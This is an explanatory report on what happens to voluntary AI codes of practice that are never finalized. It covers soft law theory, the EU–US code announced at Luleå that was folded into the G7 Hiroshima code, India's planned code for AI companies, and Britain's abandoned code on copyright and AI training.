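# What happens to voluntary AI codes of practice that are never finalized

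## What a voluntary code is, and how one ends unfinished

A voluntary code of practice is a written set of practices that organizations may choose to adopt or sign. Governments, standards bodies and companies have produced many such codes for artificial intelligence (AI), on matters such as how developers test a model before release and what they disclose about its training data. They have also left many unfinished: they announced some but never wrote them, drafted others and then dropped them, and issued others as stopgaps until a law passed, which never happened. The fate of these codes matters more broadly because much of what the developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) have promised about safety is also voluntary.

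Voluntary codes are a form of what lawyers call soft law, meaning rules that are meant to guide conduct but that no court or regulator can directly enforce. Statutes and regulations are hard law. Soft law also includes guidelines, in which an agency or association gives advice that nobody signs, and pledges, in which named organizations make a public promise. A technical standard is a specification that members of a standards body have agreed on, and it is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

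The term "voluntary code" has narrower and broader uses. In *Introduction to Voluntary Codes and Standards*, the American legal scholar Coglianese (2022) reserves "voluntary codes and standards" for texts from nongovernmental bodies and calls an agency's non-binding texts "guidance". In this usage, a code differs from a standard mainly in breadth. A building code covers a whole building, while a standard may cover one product or one of its functions. Some governments outside the United States use "code" more loosely. Industry Canada (1998), then the country's industry ministry, counted as a voluntary code any commitment that companies or associations make without a legislative requirement, whether they call it a code of conduct, a guideline or a non-regulatory agreement. AI policy mostly follows the looser usage, so a document's title is a poor guide to its force, and it is more useful to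 know who wrote it and what happens to a company that ignores it.

### From announcement to review

Canada's environmental codes are a fairly typical example of how governments develop codes. According to the Government of Canada's *Explaining the codes of practice process*, officials first study the industry, including its compliance with earlier rules. They collect good practices, many from the companies the code will cover, and invite written comments on drafts. They then publish the final text in the official gazette, remind companies of reporting deadlines, gather data on performance and check it through site visits or outside audits. Finally, they decide whether to keep the code, amend it or replace it with something enforceable, such as a regulation.

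An industry association develops a code in a similar way, but companies then choose whether to sign up. *Drafting an effective code of conduct*, advice from the Australian state regulator Consumer Affairs Victoria, recommends testing the draft on its users and warns that it may need more than one rewrite. A company that has publicly agreed to follow a code is called a signatory. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) says that an industry-led code applies only to members that sign up, and that the commission does not enforce it.

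Standards bodies vote on their drafts instead. At ASTM International, one of the largest, a task group writes the draft, which must then pass a vote at every level up to the main committee. Anyone who votes against it has to give a technical reason in writing, and the committee either changes the draft or finds the objection unpersuasive, as Coglianese describes. The usual test is consensus, meaning general agreement but not necessarily unanimity. Companies claim that a product conforms to a standard rather than signing it, and sometimes hire a laboratory to confirm the claim.

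On all these routes, outsiders can usually read the practices well before anyone is accountable for following them, because sign-up, reporting and verification come after the final version. A code that stops at the draft stage therefore describes practices but usually has no signatories, and nobody collects data on whether companies follow it.

The path can break off in several places:

- A government or company announces a code, and nobody drafts it.
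- A drafting group negotiates and cannot agree on a text.
- The drafters publish a draft for comment and never issue a final version.
- A standards body's own rules close a project that has run past its deadline.
- The drafters fold the material into another document, and the code no longer exists under its own name.
- A government issues a stopgap code, meant to cover the time until a planned law takes effect, and the law never comes.

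Some of these endings are worse than others. Material that moves into another document may reach more companies than the original code would have. A stopgap code is a finished text and may have signatories and reports, but the law that should have replaced it is missing. It can also be hard to say when a code has ended, since a draft can sit on a website for years without anyone withdrawing it.

### How much AI soft law exists

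The usual starting point is a database of 634 AI soft law programmes published between 2001 and 2019, which Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Gary Marchant of Arizona State University released in 2021. In Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance*, they reported that about 90% of the programmes dated from 2017 to 2019 and that the public sector had created 36%.

Few of the 634 were strictly codes. *Soft law 2.0*, an article about the same data on the OECD's AI policy site, counts 344 recommendations or strategies, 158 sets of principles, 60 standards, and 23 codes of conduct or professional guidelines. A company could follow only the last two kinds clause by clause, and they made up about 13% of the total.

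Only about 30% of the programmes publicly mentioned any mechanism for enforcement or implementation. Even that figure is generous, because the category ranged from third-party verification to training employees or appointing an internal champion for the subject, and a mention does not prove that anyone used the mechanism. Some organizations may also have had arrangements that they did not publish. Because Gutierrez and Marchant collected published programmes, a code that was announced but never written would have no entry of its own, so the database cannot show what share of AI codes end unfinished.

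Later counts are larger but measure different things. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) cites a dataset of more than 1,400 standards from four bodies: IEEE, ISO, ETSI and ITU-T. The increase from 60 is partly due to a broader definition, since the dataset includes "AI-related" standards as well as standards for AI itself. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) counts individual provisions instead of whole documents, in a sample that includes the European Union but not the United States or China. As of 30 July 2026, only 22% of the provisions it found on general-purpose AI were in binding law. The rest includes proposed legislation as well as soft law. The count excluded most voluntary commitments by industry, and including them would have lowered the binding share.

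Governments still depend on voluntary texts after passing a law. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) observes that almost all government efforts to regulate AI have turned to outside standards organizations, because legislatures struggle to translate legal requirements into technical ones. When a law relies on a standard that is unfinished, companies can have a legal duty but no agreed way to meet it.

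### How an unfinished text can still matter

If most soft law has no enforcement of its own, any effect it has must come largely from what people outside the drafting process decide to do. An unfinished text could influence those decisions in several ways, but most of the evidence comes from finished standards, so applying it to drafts takes some guesswork.

The simplest possibility is that companies adopt a draft early. A developer that expects the final version to look much like the draft may prefer to change its procedures while a product is still in design, and may then keep them because changing back would also cost money. But a company whose conduct matches a draft may instead have been the source of the draft, because drafters often take their best practices from the industry, as the Canadian process shows.

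Another government or standards body can also reuse definitions, lists of risks or whole clauses from an unfinished text, which then has influence under another title. With finished standards, lawmakers often go further and incorporate them by reference, which means that a law makes a standard binding by naming it, without reprinting it. Coglianese gives the example of a 2008 American statute that required the federal consumer safety agency to turn particular ASTM toy standards into mandatory rules. Incorporation is one form of legal backing, a term that covers any law that rewards following a text, penalizes ignoring it or refers to it. An abandoned draft seems more likely to be copied than incorporated, since it has no settled edition for a law to cite.

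Buyers are a third party with leverage. A contract can make almost any document binding between the two sides, finished or not, as long as it identifies the version. In one American dispute that Coglianese describes, two companies trading crude oil had agreed that an independent inspector would measure the cargo by published industry standards. The inspector did not follow them, and the court held that such a failure invalidates the measurement, even where the contract makes the inspector's finding conclusive. For AI, The Regulatory Review's *Procurement as an AI Governance Change Agent* (2022) argues that soft law can promote responsible purchasing. Other gatekeepers can have a similar influence. In Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem*, Marchant points to stem cell research, where top journals publish only scientists who show that they follow the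 field's agreed standards.

Courts are the most complicated channel. In a negligence case, the injured person tries to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care, and a written industry standard can help the jury decide what reasonable care would have been. New Mexico's model jury instruction, NMOneSource's *Ordinary care; evidence*, states the common position that compliance with industry standards or codes is evidence of ordinary care but is not conclusive. Either side can use such evidence. In a case about an elevator accident, Nevada's supreme court upheld an instruction that the jury must presume both the maker and the owner negligent if a breach of the industry's safety code had led to the injury. In a case about a power saw, the manufacturer cited its compliance with a voluntary standard in its defence. A Pennsylvania court excluded such a standard in a case about an electric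 hoist because the claim was one of strict liability, where the maker's care is not at issue.

The power saw case suggests how a court might treat a draft. According to Coglianese, the judges accepted the voluntary standard because it reasonably reflected industry custom. They refused a federal workplace regulation because the agency could set a level of care above what the industry would consider reasonable. On that reasoning, an unfinished code would carry weight roughly in proportion to how many companies already followed it, and an ambitious draft that nobody had adopted would carry little. A claimant might still use the draft more narrowly, to show that the company knew of a risk and a precaution against it.

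Regulators have weaker grounds for acting against a company when a code is never finalized. Industry Canada warned that breaking a code's terms can lead to regulatory or civil liability, but that risk hardly applies to a company that never accepted the terms.

### The shadow of hierarchy

These channels suggest that a text can still have influence after its authors abandon it. Many political scientists would expect the opposite. They argue that companies regulate themselves because a government is threatening to regulate them, and lose interest when the threat goes away. They call this threat the "shadow of hierarchy", hierarchy being the state's power to impose rules. *Soft law 2.0* uses the familiar example of the age-rating system that video game publishers created to avoid government regulation.

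European environmental policy offers some evidence for this view. In a 2008 article, *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy*, Heritier and Sandra Eckert found that the threat of legislation prompted industries to offer voluntary agreements. Once an agreement had headed off the law, officials put little pressure on companies to carry it out. That pattern also supports critics who argue that voluntary codes delay laws. But performance differed between the two sectors in the study, and Heritier and Eckert attribute the difference to market incentives.

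A threat of legislation can also backfire. *Political Contestation in the Shadow of Hierarchy* (Meyer 2012) traces an attempt to agree on a standard freight container for use within Europe. Companies that combined rail and road transport had begun the work themselves in the 1990s, at the European standards body CEN, and by May 1997 they had a preliminary agreement on two sizes. In 2003 the European Commission stepped in to help. It proposed to recognize the design as an official European standard and hinted at further legislation if the industry did not adopt it. The Commission did not explain what that legislation would contain, and rumours spread of tax incentives and of a deadline for removing other containers from the market. The industry took the threat seriously, and the standard-setting process began to fail almost at once. Meyer argues that the threat exposed a technical negotiation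 to political conflict. Presumably companies that had invested in other containers had little reason to fight the standard until it seemed that it might become compulsory.

This is a single case in an unusual industry, so it can't show how often threats backfire. But it undermines the stronger claim in the literature that self-regulation cannot succeed without a threat, because the container companies made their progress before the Commission intervened. It also makes it harder to tell why any code was abandoned while a law was pending. The drafters may have stopped because the threat was too weak, or because it was strong enough to set companies against each other.

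The two accounts lead to different predictions about what happens after a planned law falls through. If companies adopted the practices because of the threat of legislation, they should drop the ones that cost them money and keep only those that pay for themselves. They should keep the practices after the bill fails if their reason was pressure from customers, insurers or courts.

### Three questions for every case

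Telling these accounts apart requires knowing three things about each unfinished code: what text existed when work stopped, which of its practices companies adopted, and what those companies would have done if the code had never existed. Researchers call the third the counterfactual. It is by far the hardest to establish, as an invented example shows.

Suppose a ministry publishes a draft code asking chatbot developers to hire outside testers before each release. After an election, the new minister drops it. Two years later, five of the country's six chatbot developers hire outside testers. Anyone can read the draft and find out with a few phone calls what the companies do now, so the code seems to have worked even though it was never finalized.

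But one of the five was already hiring testers before the draft appeared, and had explained its method to the drafters. Two others started because a large bank refused to buy a chatbot without a test report. A fourth started after an embarrassing public failure. Only the fifth gives the draft as its reason, and that company has an interest in looking responsive to government. So the draft may have changed the conduct of one company or none, or of three if the bank's lawyers took their demand for a test report from the draft.

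Knowing whether a practice began before or after the draft helps narrow the range, as does knowing whether a company's policy repeats an odd phrase or number from the draft that appears nowhere else. Similar companies in a country without a draft are a useful comparison, though they usually differ in other ways too. Companies' own statements are weaker evidence, since a company may credit a code to please a government or deny its influence to discourage the next one. A draft can also have a negative effect. The sixth developer may have planned its own outside testing and postponed it to avoid having to rebuild the programme after the final version.

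## Codes announced but never published: the EU–US code and India's code for AI companies

Two AI codes were announced, but neither seems to have been published, even as a draft. In May 2023 the European Union and the United States promised a joint code of conduct for AI developers within weeks. In November 2024 the Indian press reported that the country's IT ministry would release a code for AI companies early the next year. The EU–US plan contributed to an international code that several of the largest developers now report on. In India, a set of general guidelines replaced the planned code.

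### The promise at Luleå

The EU and the United States set up the Trade and Technology Council (TTC) in 2021 as a forum where American cabinet members and European commissioners met about twice a year. It could not make law. Fahey (2024), in *Legal Convergence Through Soft Law?*, describes it as a soft law vehicle that worked outside the EU's procedure for concluding treaties and produced mostly soft law.

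The council held its fourth meeting in Luleå, Sweden, on 31 May 2023. Margrethe Vestager, the European Commission vice-president for digital policy, told reporters there that a draft AI code would follow "within the next weeks". She hoped that industry would have a final proposal to sign "very, very soon", according to The Star's *EU tech chief sees draft voluntary AI code within weeks* (2023). The US Secretary of State, Antony Blinken, said that any like-minded country could join. The Star's *EU, US to ready voluntary AI code of conduct* reported that Vestager hoped the partners would include Canada, Britain, Japan and India.

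Both sides were worried about the time before any law could apply. ChatGPT had been public for six months, and the EU AI Act was still in negotiation. In The New Daily's *‘We need to act now’* (2023), Vestager estimated that the Act would take effect in two and a half to three years at best, which she called "way too late". The code was meant to serve as a stopgap in Europe until then. The United States had no comparable law on the way, so the code would have been filling a gap there with no clear end.

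The EU–US code never got beyond an outline. Vestager mentioned watermarking (embedding a signal that identifies material as AI-generated) and external audits. The law firm Covington described the goal as non-binding international standards on risk audits, transparency and other requirements for AI developers. The EU and US planned to take the finished code to the leaders of the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies in which the EU also takes part, and encourage companies to sign up.

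The AI section of the meeting's official record, the White House's *U.S.-EU Joint Statement of the Trade and Technology Council* (2023), does not mention a code. The two sides agreed to give generative AI more weight in an existing joint roadmap on measuring AI risks. Expert groups working under that roadmap had so far produced a list of 65 shared terms. The two sides also said this work would complement the G7's process on AI.

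*A Recap of the US-EU Trade and Technology Council Meeting* (Hendrix, 2023), an interview from the same week with Mark Scott, who had covered the event for Politico, helps explain the difference. Scott said Vestager had told him that the Commission wrote a two-page briefing note by itself and that she handed it to the US Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, over lunch. He said the topic had been added to the agenda at the last minute and nobody yet knew whether the Commerce Department and the White House would agree. He thought it would be difficult to get the two sides to agree on a code "beyond platitudes".

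When the public heard about the transatlantic code, it was a two-page draft that one side had written and the other had only just received. "Within weeks" therefore looks more like a European hope than a joint schedule, although Blinken publicly endorsed the plan. The language later became vaguer. In a discussion published by CEPA, a Washington think tank, a speaker involved in the talks referred to "voluntary principles, code of conduct, and commitments", which could describe almost any kind of soft law.

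### The move to the G7

The G7 leaders had launched an AI initiative, the Hiroshima Process, on 19 May 2023, twelve days before the Luleå meeting. In October they agreed on eleven guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for organizations developing advanced AI systems. No separate EU–US code appeared. At the TTC's sixth meeting, in April 2024, the two sides encouraged developers to apply the Hiroshima code (White House, *U.S-EU Joint Statement of the Trade and Technology Council*, 2024). Fahey wrote that the TTC appeared to be ending that year.

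The list of meeting results in the European Commission's April 2024 factsheet, *EU-US Trade and Technology Council (2021-2024)* (2024), does not mention the promise of a separate transatlantic code. The first result listed for Luleå is "G7 AI code of conduct initiated", and the entry for the next meeting, in January 2024, describes the same code as "endorsed".

There is a reasonable case for the Commission's version. Scott and Covington both reported in mid-2023, before anyone knew the outcome, that the plan was to present the code to the G7. In the European Commission's *Commission Welcomes G7 Leaders' Agreement on Guiding Principles* (2023), officials already traced their work on the G7 code to the announcement of 31 May, so they did not invent the link later to cover a failure. A later passage in the factsheet more carefully describes the TTC as launching "first discussions" on a code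 that its members then pursued through the G7.

But the G7 process already existed when the ministers met at Luleå, and their joint statement treated it as something separate. Vestager had promised a draft by two governments within weeks, but the G7 code came after five months and was written by seven countries and the EU. No EU–US draft was published, so it is also impossible to tell how much of the Commission's note went into the G7 code. The G7 principles include a labelling system for AI-generated content, which resembles Vestager's watermarking idea, but the White House had obtained a similar pledge from American companies that July. The idea was common enough that the G7 could have taken it from another source.

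The factsheet therefore fairly describes where the work went, but it relabels what the two governments had announced. The Commission wrote "initiated" where "contributed to" would have been accurate. Its wording would make the EU–US code a success, although the code Vestager originally promised was never written. This report counts it as an unfinished code whose drafters moved to another forum before they had a draft.

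### What the Hiroshima code asks for

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that runs the related reporting scheme, sorts the code's eleven actions into seven themes in *Inside AI risk management*. Most of the themes cover how an AI developer identifies and evaluates risks, manages them and secures its information, reports publicly, organizes its governance, handles incidents, and marks the origin of content. The last two are broader and cover research and investment, and the advancement of human and global interests.

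When the G7 adopted the code, the Commission said that it would announce the first signatories "in the near future". The G7 then followed up through reporting. According to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* (2024), the members asked the OECD during Italy's 2024 presidency to develop a way to monitor whether organizations applied the code. After a pilot with 20 organizations, the reporting scheme opened on 7 February 2025.

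Under the rules in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, an organization participates by describing its practices in a questionnaire and attesting that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge. It is supposed to report again at least every twelve months. The OECD publishes the answers in full but does not verify them, and it states that recognition under the scheme does not certify compliance with the code. Outsiders can therefore see what a company claims to do and hold it to that claim later, but they get no independent opinion on whether the claim is true.

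### Who has reported

Nineteen organizations took part in the first round, in April 2025. According to the OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency*, they included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Japanese telecommunications companies and a preparatory school in Korea. The total reached 25 by the end of the year. The OECD's list shows another 35 reports between the start of 2026 and late November.

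| Reports by country of the organization | 2025 | 2026, to late November |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 9 | 8 |
| United States | 7 | 7 |
| France | 0 | 10 |
| Canada | 2 | 4 |
| Other countries | 7 | 6 |
| Total | 25 | 35 |

The growth comes almost entirely from France, which held the G7 presidency in 2026 and hosted the launch of a revised questionnaire that May. Japan, which held the presidency when the G7 wrote the code, supplied the largest group of organizations in the first year. This suggests that encouragement from a host government is a major reason organizations join, though the revised questionnaire was also simpler for small companies, and many of the French newcomers are small.

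Among frontier developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft reported in both 2025 and 2026. Google reported in 2025, and an unnamed American entry in 2026 is probably its second report. Meta and xAI do not appear in either year. Amazon reported in October 2025 but had not reported again by late November 2026. About 16 of the 25 organizations that reported in 2025 had filed a second report by then.

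Pledges to report have so far been a poor guide to which organizations actually do. At the May 2026 launch, OECD (2026) named more than 50 organizations that had committed to using the new version. Six months later, only about 20 of them were on the list of published reports. Amazon, SoftBank, Capgemini and the French developer Mistral AI were among those missing, while several organizations that had not pledged, including Anthropic and Hitachi, did report. Some of the missing organizations may just be late, since the OECD accepts reports at any time and will use those it receives by 15 January 2027 for its next analysis. This is a small example of a voluntary promise, but a fairly clear one, because it can be checked against a public list.

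Governments have been easier to recruit than companies. Brookings counts 57 countries in the "Friends Group" that supports the Hiroshima process. Joining requires little of a government and does not oblige any company to report.

### What the reports show

Perset and Fialho Esposito analysed 20 of the first submissions for the OECD. EACCNY's *OECD finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers* announced the main finding, that many organizations were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risks. These included adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail or misbehave. Hersey (2025) notes in *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?* that the reports varied widely, partly because the questionnaire left so much room for free text.

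The 2026 version combines tick-boxes with written answers, so practices can at least be counted. OECD's *Governing agentic AI* covers 31 organizations' reports from June to September 2026. Of these organizations, 26 build or deploy AI agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks with some independence. Twenty of the 26 report specific practices for identifying the risks of agents. Only eight describe assessing the whole system, including the underlying model, the tools an agent can use and the data it can reach. This information about a fairly new risk is useful and would have been hard to collect without a common questionnaire. But the 31 organizations volunteered and wrote their own answers, so the developers with the weakest practices are probably not among them.

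It is much less clear that the code changed what any of these companies do. A report shows how a company tests its models, but not when or why it started. The OECD asked about motives when it interviewed 11 of the first 19 participants for *The HAIP reporting framework*. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications says on its page for the scheme, *Reporting Framework*, that participants found internal benefits such as better coordination. This is believable, since filling in the form requires contacting several departments. But it is evidence about the effect of writing a report, and a company could have coordinated better without changing how it tests its models.

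Hersey's more telling observation is that the reporting organizations emphasized EU legislation as an influence on how they govern AI. If they are following binding European rules, the Hiroshima code may mostly be a place to describe work they were doing for other reasons. They could also be citing the law because it applies to them while using the code for details. The reports alone are not enough to determine which explanation is right.

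The code's text arrived five months after Luleå, which is quick for an international agreement, but public reporting on its use came late for a stopgap. The first reports appeared in April 2025, almost two years after Luleå and less than four months before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply. For most of the period that worried Vestager, the public could read the code but had no systematic way to find out who followed it.

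### India's code for AI companies

India was among the partners Vestager had hoped for. In November 2024 the Economic Times reported that India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology was preparing a voluntary code of conduct and ethics for AI companies. Inc42's *Govt Working On Voluntary Codes Of Conduct For AI Companies*, which relays that report, says the ministry expected to release the code early in 2025. The code would set out broad principles for training, deploying and selling large language models, the type of system behind chatbots, and for identifying misuse. One unnamed official said that a law on AI was "still some time away" and that the ministry was trying to get industry to agree on common principles. Another pointed to the G7's 11-point Hiroshima code and said that the Indian text would be completely different but that "the idea will be the same".

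Earlier in 2024, the ministry had issued an advisory requiring companies to get explicit government permission before offering untested or unreliable AI models to Indian users, but it later withdrew the advisory. A voluntary code may have looked like a way to keep some influence over developers without repeating that experience.

The draft report that came out in January 2025 covered AI governance in general. The ministry appointed a drafting committee in July and released the final text, the *India AI Governance Guidelines*, on 5 November 2025. The committee concluded that India did not need a separate AI law at that stage, since existing laws could deal with many of the risks. It listed "Adopt voluntary commitments" among the short-term priorities and advised companies to adopt voluntary frameworks, publish transparency reports and give users a way to complain. Regulators might later make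 some baseline measures mandatory.

The guidelines thus recommend the sort of document officials had described a year earlier. They do not replace it very well, because companies do not sign them and much of their content is addressed to government departments. Sinha (2025), in *India's New AI Governance Plan is Much Ado About Nothing*, read them as a plan for industry self-regulation and noted that the form of any future industry codes was still open. Sinha also pointed out that the government had chosen binding rules for one politically sensitive subject, the labelling of deepfakes.

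In 2026 the discussion moved towards regulation. In April a new government body, the Artificial Intelligence Governance and Economic Group, was preparing to argue for a unified legal framework for AI companies (Aryan, *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies*, 2026). On 8 October the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised a draft paper on AI regulation within 30 days and said that industry would have a key role (Business Standard, *Govt to release draft AI regulation paper within 30 days*, 2026). The paper had still not been published by 6 December, and the ministry blamed the delay on developments in advanced AI models (Hindustan Times, *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed*, 2026).

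By early December 2026, the ministry does not appear to have published a separate voluntary code. The evidence is indirect, because no official has announced that the project is over. Business Standard's *Industry experts call for India-specific AI safety rules, not US model* (2026) reported in October that people in the industry were still asking for a safety framework suited to India's languages and its focus on applications. They would have had less reason to ask if the ministry had published the code discussed in early 2025. The code may yet return as part of whatever follows the consultation paper, probably under another name.

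### What could companies follow?

No company could have complied with either code, because neither had a published text. A developer might have started work on watermarking after hearing Vestager's remarks, but it could not have known which method to use or what an auditor would look for. The Indian outline was even vaguer. Courts and buyers also had no text to cite. Any influence the two codes had would therefore have come mainly through their successors.

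The Hiroshima code has numbered actions, a questionnaire tied to them and a public list of who has answered. The Indian guidelines refer companies to voluntary frameworks in general, and there is no comparable list of company responses. The Indian IT services group Infosys has reported publicly on its AI practices, in December 2025 and October 2026, but it did so under the G7's Hiroshima scheme.

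The threat of legislation may partly explain the difference. Companies that joined the Hiroshima scheme knew that the AI Act was coming and said that EU law shaped their approach. In India, officials said in 2024 that a law was some way off, and the 2025 guidelines confirmed it, so companies had little to gain by pressing for a code. The theory of the shadow of hierarchy would predict this contrast. It would also predict more interest from Indian industry once the government began to plan a legal framework in 2026. The calls for an India-specific framework that October fit this prediction, although asking the government for a framework is not the same as agreeing to follow one. A simpler possible explanation for the whole contrast is that the G7 already had a negotiating process backed by a summit, while the Indian code had only been reported in a newspaper story citing two anonymous officials.

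An announcement alone could still have done some harm if companies postponed their own plans or legislators felt less urgency. There is no good evidence that either happened here. The EU–US announcement had little time to cause such delays, because negotiations on the AI Act continued throughout and the G7 produced its code within months. Harm is more plausible in India, where companies have now had two years to wait.

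## Britain's copyright and AI code, abandoned in negotiation

Britain's planned code got further than India's or the EU–US one because AI developers and the creative industries negotiated over it. In 2023 the Intellectual Property Office (IPO), the government agency responsible for copyright policy, brought the two sides together to write a voluntary code on training AI with copyright works. The government abandoned the talks about eight months later, and the group does not appear to have published a draft.

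### What the two sides disagreed about

To train a large model, a developer copies huge numbers of articles, books, images and songs. Someone first collects the works into a dataset. The developer then downloads them, converts them into a usable format and may copy them again during training.

According to the UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), anyone who copies a protected work in the UK needs a licence unless an exception applies. One exception covers temporary copies that are an essential part of a technological process, such as those in a web browser's cache. Another covers data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material, but only for non-commercial research. Some developers have cited these exceptions, but commercial AI training doesn't clearly qualify for either.

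It was less clear whether a finished model contains copies of the works it was trained on. Google told the government that its models store "learned relationships", while publishers pointed to a model that had reproduced text from a Harry Potter novel word for word. Training abroad raised another problem, because copyright normally follows the law of the country where the copying takes place. Large developers say they train their main models outside the UK, usually in the United States, where they rely on fair use, a defence that courts assess case by case. A British photographer with strong rights at home could therefore have no claim under British law over copies that a company made in California.

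The creative industries insisted that developers must get permission from copyright owners, and they wanted payment. Many AI companies replied that data mining exceptions or fair use already covered training (Complete Music Update, *Planned UK code of practice on copyright and AI shelved*, 2024).

### From promise to impasse

The government first planned a new copyright exception for data mining, which would have helped AI companies, but dropped it after the creative industries objected. In March 2023 it proposed a code instead. The IPO said the code would make data mining licences more available, help AI firms overcome barriers and protect rights holders.

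In June the IPO confirmed that it had convened a working group. According to Complete Music Update, its members included the technology companies IBM, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Stability AI, and the music industry groups UK Music, the record label association BPI, the Music Publishers Association and the Council of Music Makers.

The group missed its target of reaching an agreement in autumn 2023. The government still hoped to finish by the end of the year, but the full group had held its last meeting on 12 October, according to Pinsent Masons' *UK AI copyright code initiative abandoned*. The Financial Times reported on 5 February 2024 that officials had shelved the code. The government confirmed this the next day, writing that the group "will not be able to agree an effective voluntary code".

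Michelle Donelan, then the technology secretary, told a House of Lords committee that the talks had produced some "commonality" on transparency. Ministers would now deal with both sectors directly and look for ways to let rights holders find out whether developers had used their work. She did not rule out legislation.

The government had reason to try a code before legislating. It had just lost a fight over changing the law, and it wanted AI companies to grow in Britain without damaging the creative industries, which accounted for about 8% of the economy's output in 2022. If both sides had written a code together, ministers would not have had to choose between them.

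### Why the talks failed

Several lawyers were not surprised that the code was abandoned. In City AM's *AI code of conduct ‘always doomed to fail’ say UK lawyers*, Andana Streng of the law firm Addleshaw Goddard argued that AI companies were never likely to produce such a code. Tracing where training data came from and how a model generates an output takes money and human oversight. Streng thought the largest companies could probably absorb the cost, but that it might make some business models unviable. Paul Joseph of Linklaters said "it was difficult to understand what the code was intended to achieve".

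Joseph's objection seems the more important one. The IPO wanted to make licences easier to get, but the two sides disagreed about whether developers needed licences at all. A voluntary code can help companies work out how to meet an obligation they accept, but it is a poor way to decide whether the obligation exists, because almost any wording implies that one side is right.

Both sides could also hope to get more outside the talks. Rights holders had just defeated one exception, and they believed that existing law was on their side. Getty Images, a photo agency, had been suing Stability AI, one of the technology companies in the working group, in London since January 2023 over the practice the group was discussing. By the time the talks collapsed, the New York Times was suing Microsoft and OpenAI in the United States. The developers could train their models in other countries, wait for American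 courts to rule on fair use, and lobby for a new British exception.

If the talks failed, no default rule would take effect and the existing law would continue, so neither side had to fear a bad outcome on a particular date. That law formally favoured rights holders, but in practice it favoured developers, because creators usually couldn't find out which works a company had copied.

There was a threat of legislation, but nobody could tell which side a law would favour, so it was a weak form of the "shadow of hierarchy" that is supposed to push companies towards agreement. A more specific threat might have worked better by giving both sides something to avoid. For example, ministers could have announced that, without a code by December, developers would have to list their sources and rights holders would have to accept a standard licence fee. The Lords committee did recommend that the government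 prepare to settle the dispute itself if the talks had not succeeded by spring 2024. But it published this on 2 February, almost four months after the last full meeting, and did not say what terms should apply if the talks failed.

It is therefore probably too strong to say that the British code was always doomed. Developers later signed an EU code with a copyright chapter, but that code helped them meet existing legal duties. The British group had no comparable legal backing.

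### A new exception, proposed and dropped

Holding out soon looked sensible for the developers. In December 2024 a new Labour government opened a consultation on copyright and AI. It preferred a broad data mining exception that would let developers train on any work they had lawful access to, unless the rights holder had opted out in a machine-readable form. The other options were to leave the law unchanged, require licences in all cases, or create a broad exception without an opt-out.

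The consultation drew 11,520 responses. Of those that chose an option, 81% wanted stronger copyright with licences in all cases, 10% wanted no change and only 3% supported the government's plan. Many people sent in template letters, so these figures reflect how well the creative industries organized more than what the public thought. But several developers disliked the plan too. They expected that an easy opt-out would lead so many rights holders to opt out that the exception would be of little use.

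The dispute then moved to Parliament, where members tried to amend a data bill to extend copyright and transparency rules to models trained overseas. The amendments failed, but the resulting Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 required the government to publish an economic impact assessment and a report on the use of copyright works in AI development. The report was due within nine months of the Act's passage on 19 June 2025 (Wilkins, 2026, *Report on copyright and artificial intelligence presented to UK Parliament*), and the government published it on 18 March 2026, the last day allowed.

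Before that, in November and December 2025, officials had held four technical working groups with both sectors. Participants in the group on transparency generally agreed that disclosure should be useful to rights holders, but not on how detailed it should be. The same disagreement had come up in the consultation, where news publishers asked for file names and the identifiers of individual works, while technology companies wanted high-level summaries. Some respondents had suggested a compromise in which developers would publish their sources by dataset and give details of individual works only to a rights holder checking for a specific breach. The groups did not adopt this compromise, though it could have been a workable basis for a code.

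In the March 2026 report, the government dropped the opt-out exception as its preferred option and said it would not change copyright law until it was confident that a reform would work. It also decided not to intervene in the licensing market for now. It proposed working with industry on best practice for disclosing training data, labelling AI-generated content, and using technical tools to control access to works. Two years after giving up on a voluntary code, Britain was again planning voluntary guidance, though on narrower subjects. The emphasis on transparency is the most visible legacy of the original talks, where it was the one area in which Donelan had reported common ground.

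Progress since then has been slow. In the petition *Protect creators' rights*, Phelan asked for a legal duty to disclose the works used in training, and the government replied on 27 August 2026 that it was still considering what role transparency could play. On 13 October, the House of Commons committee chair Caroline Dinenage asked in a letter, *AI and copyright* (2026), which minister was now responsible for the subject, because a departmental reorganization had left this unclear. She also asked when the government would publish its review of how creators can control their works online, which is to cover best practice on disclosure. No new British code on AI training appears to have come out by early December 2026.

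### The courts have not settled it either

The lawsuit against Stability AI, the obvious chance to find out what British law requires, did not answer the main question. By the time of the trial, Getty accepted there was no evidence that Stability had trained its model in the UK, and it dropped the claims about training, as summarized in HLC's *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)*.

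Getty's remaining claim was a narrower one of secondary infringement, which covers importing or dealing in an infringing copy that someone else made. The High Court ruled on 4 November 2025 that a model can count as an infringing copy even if a company trained it abroad. But the model would have to contain a copy of a protected work, and the judge found that Stability's image generator did not. The judge also found that a company does not import a model by letting British users reach it on a remote server, which is how most people use AI. Getty won only a limited point on trade marks.

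On 16 December Getty received permission to appeal on secondary infringement, according to Shepherd and Wedderburn's *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025). Getty took the case to the Court of Appeal in November 2026, a hearing previewed in Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. Even a win for Getty would not settle whether training in Britain without a licence is lawful, because the claim about training is no longer part of the case.

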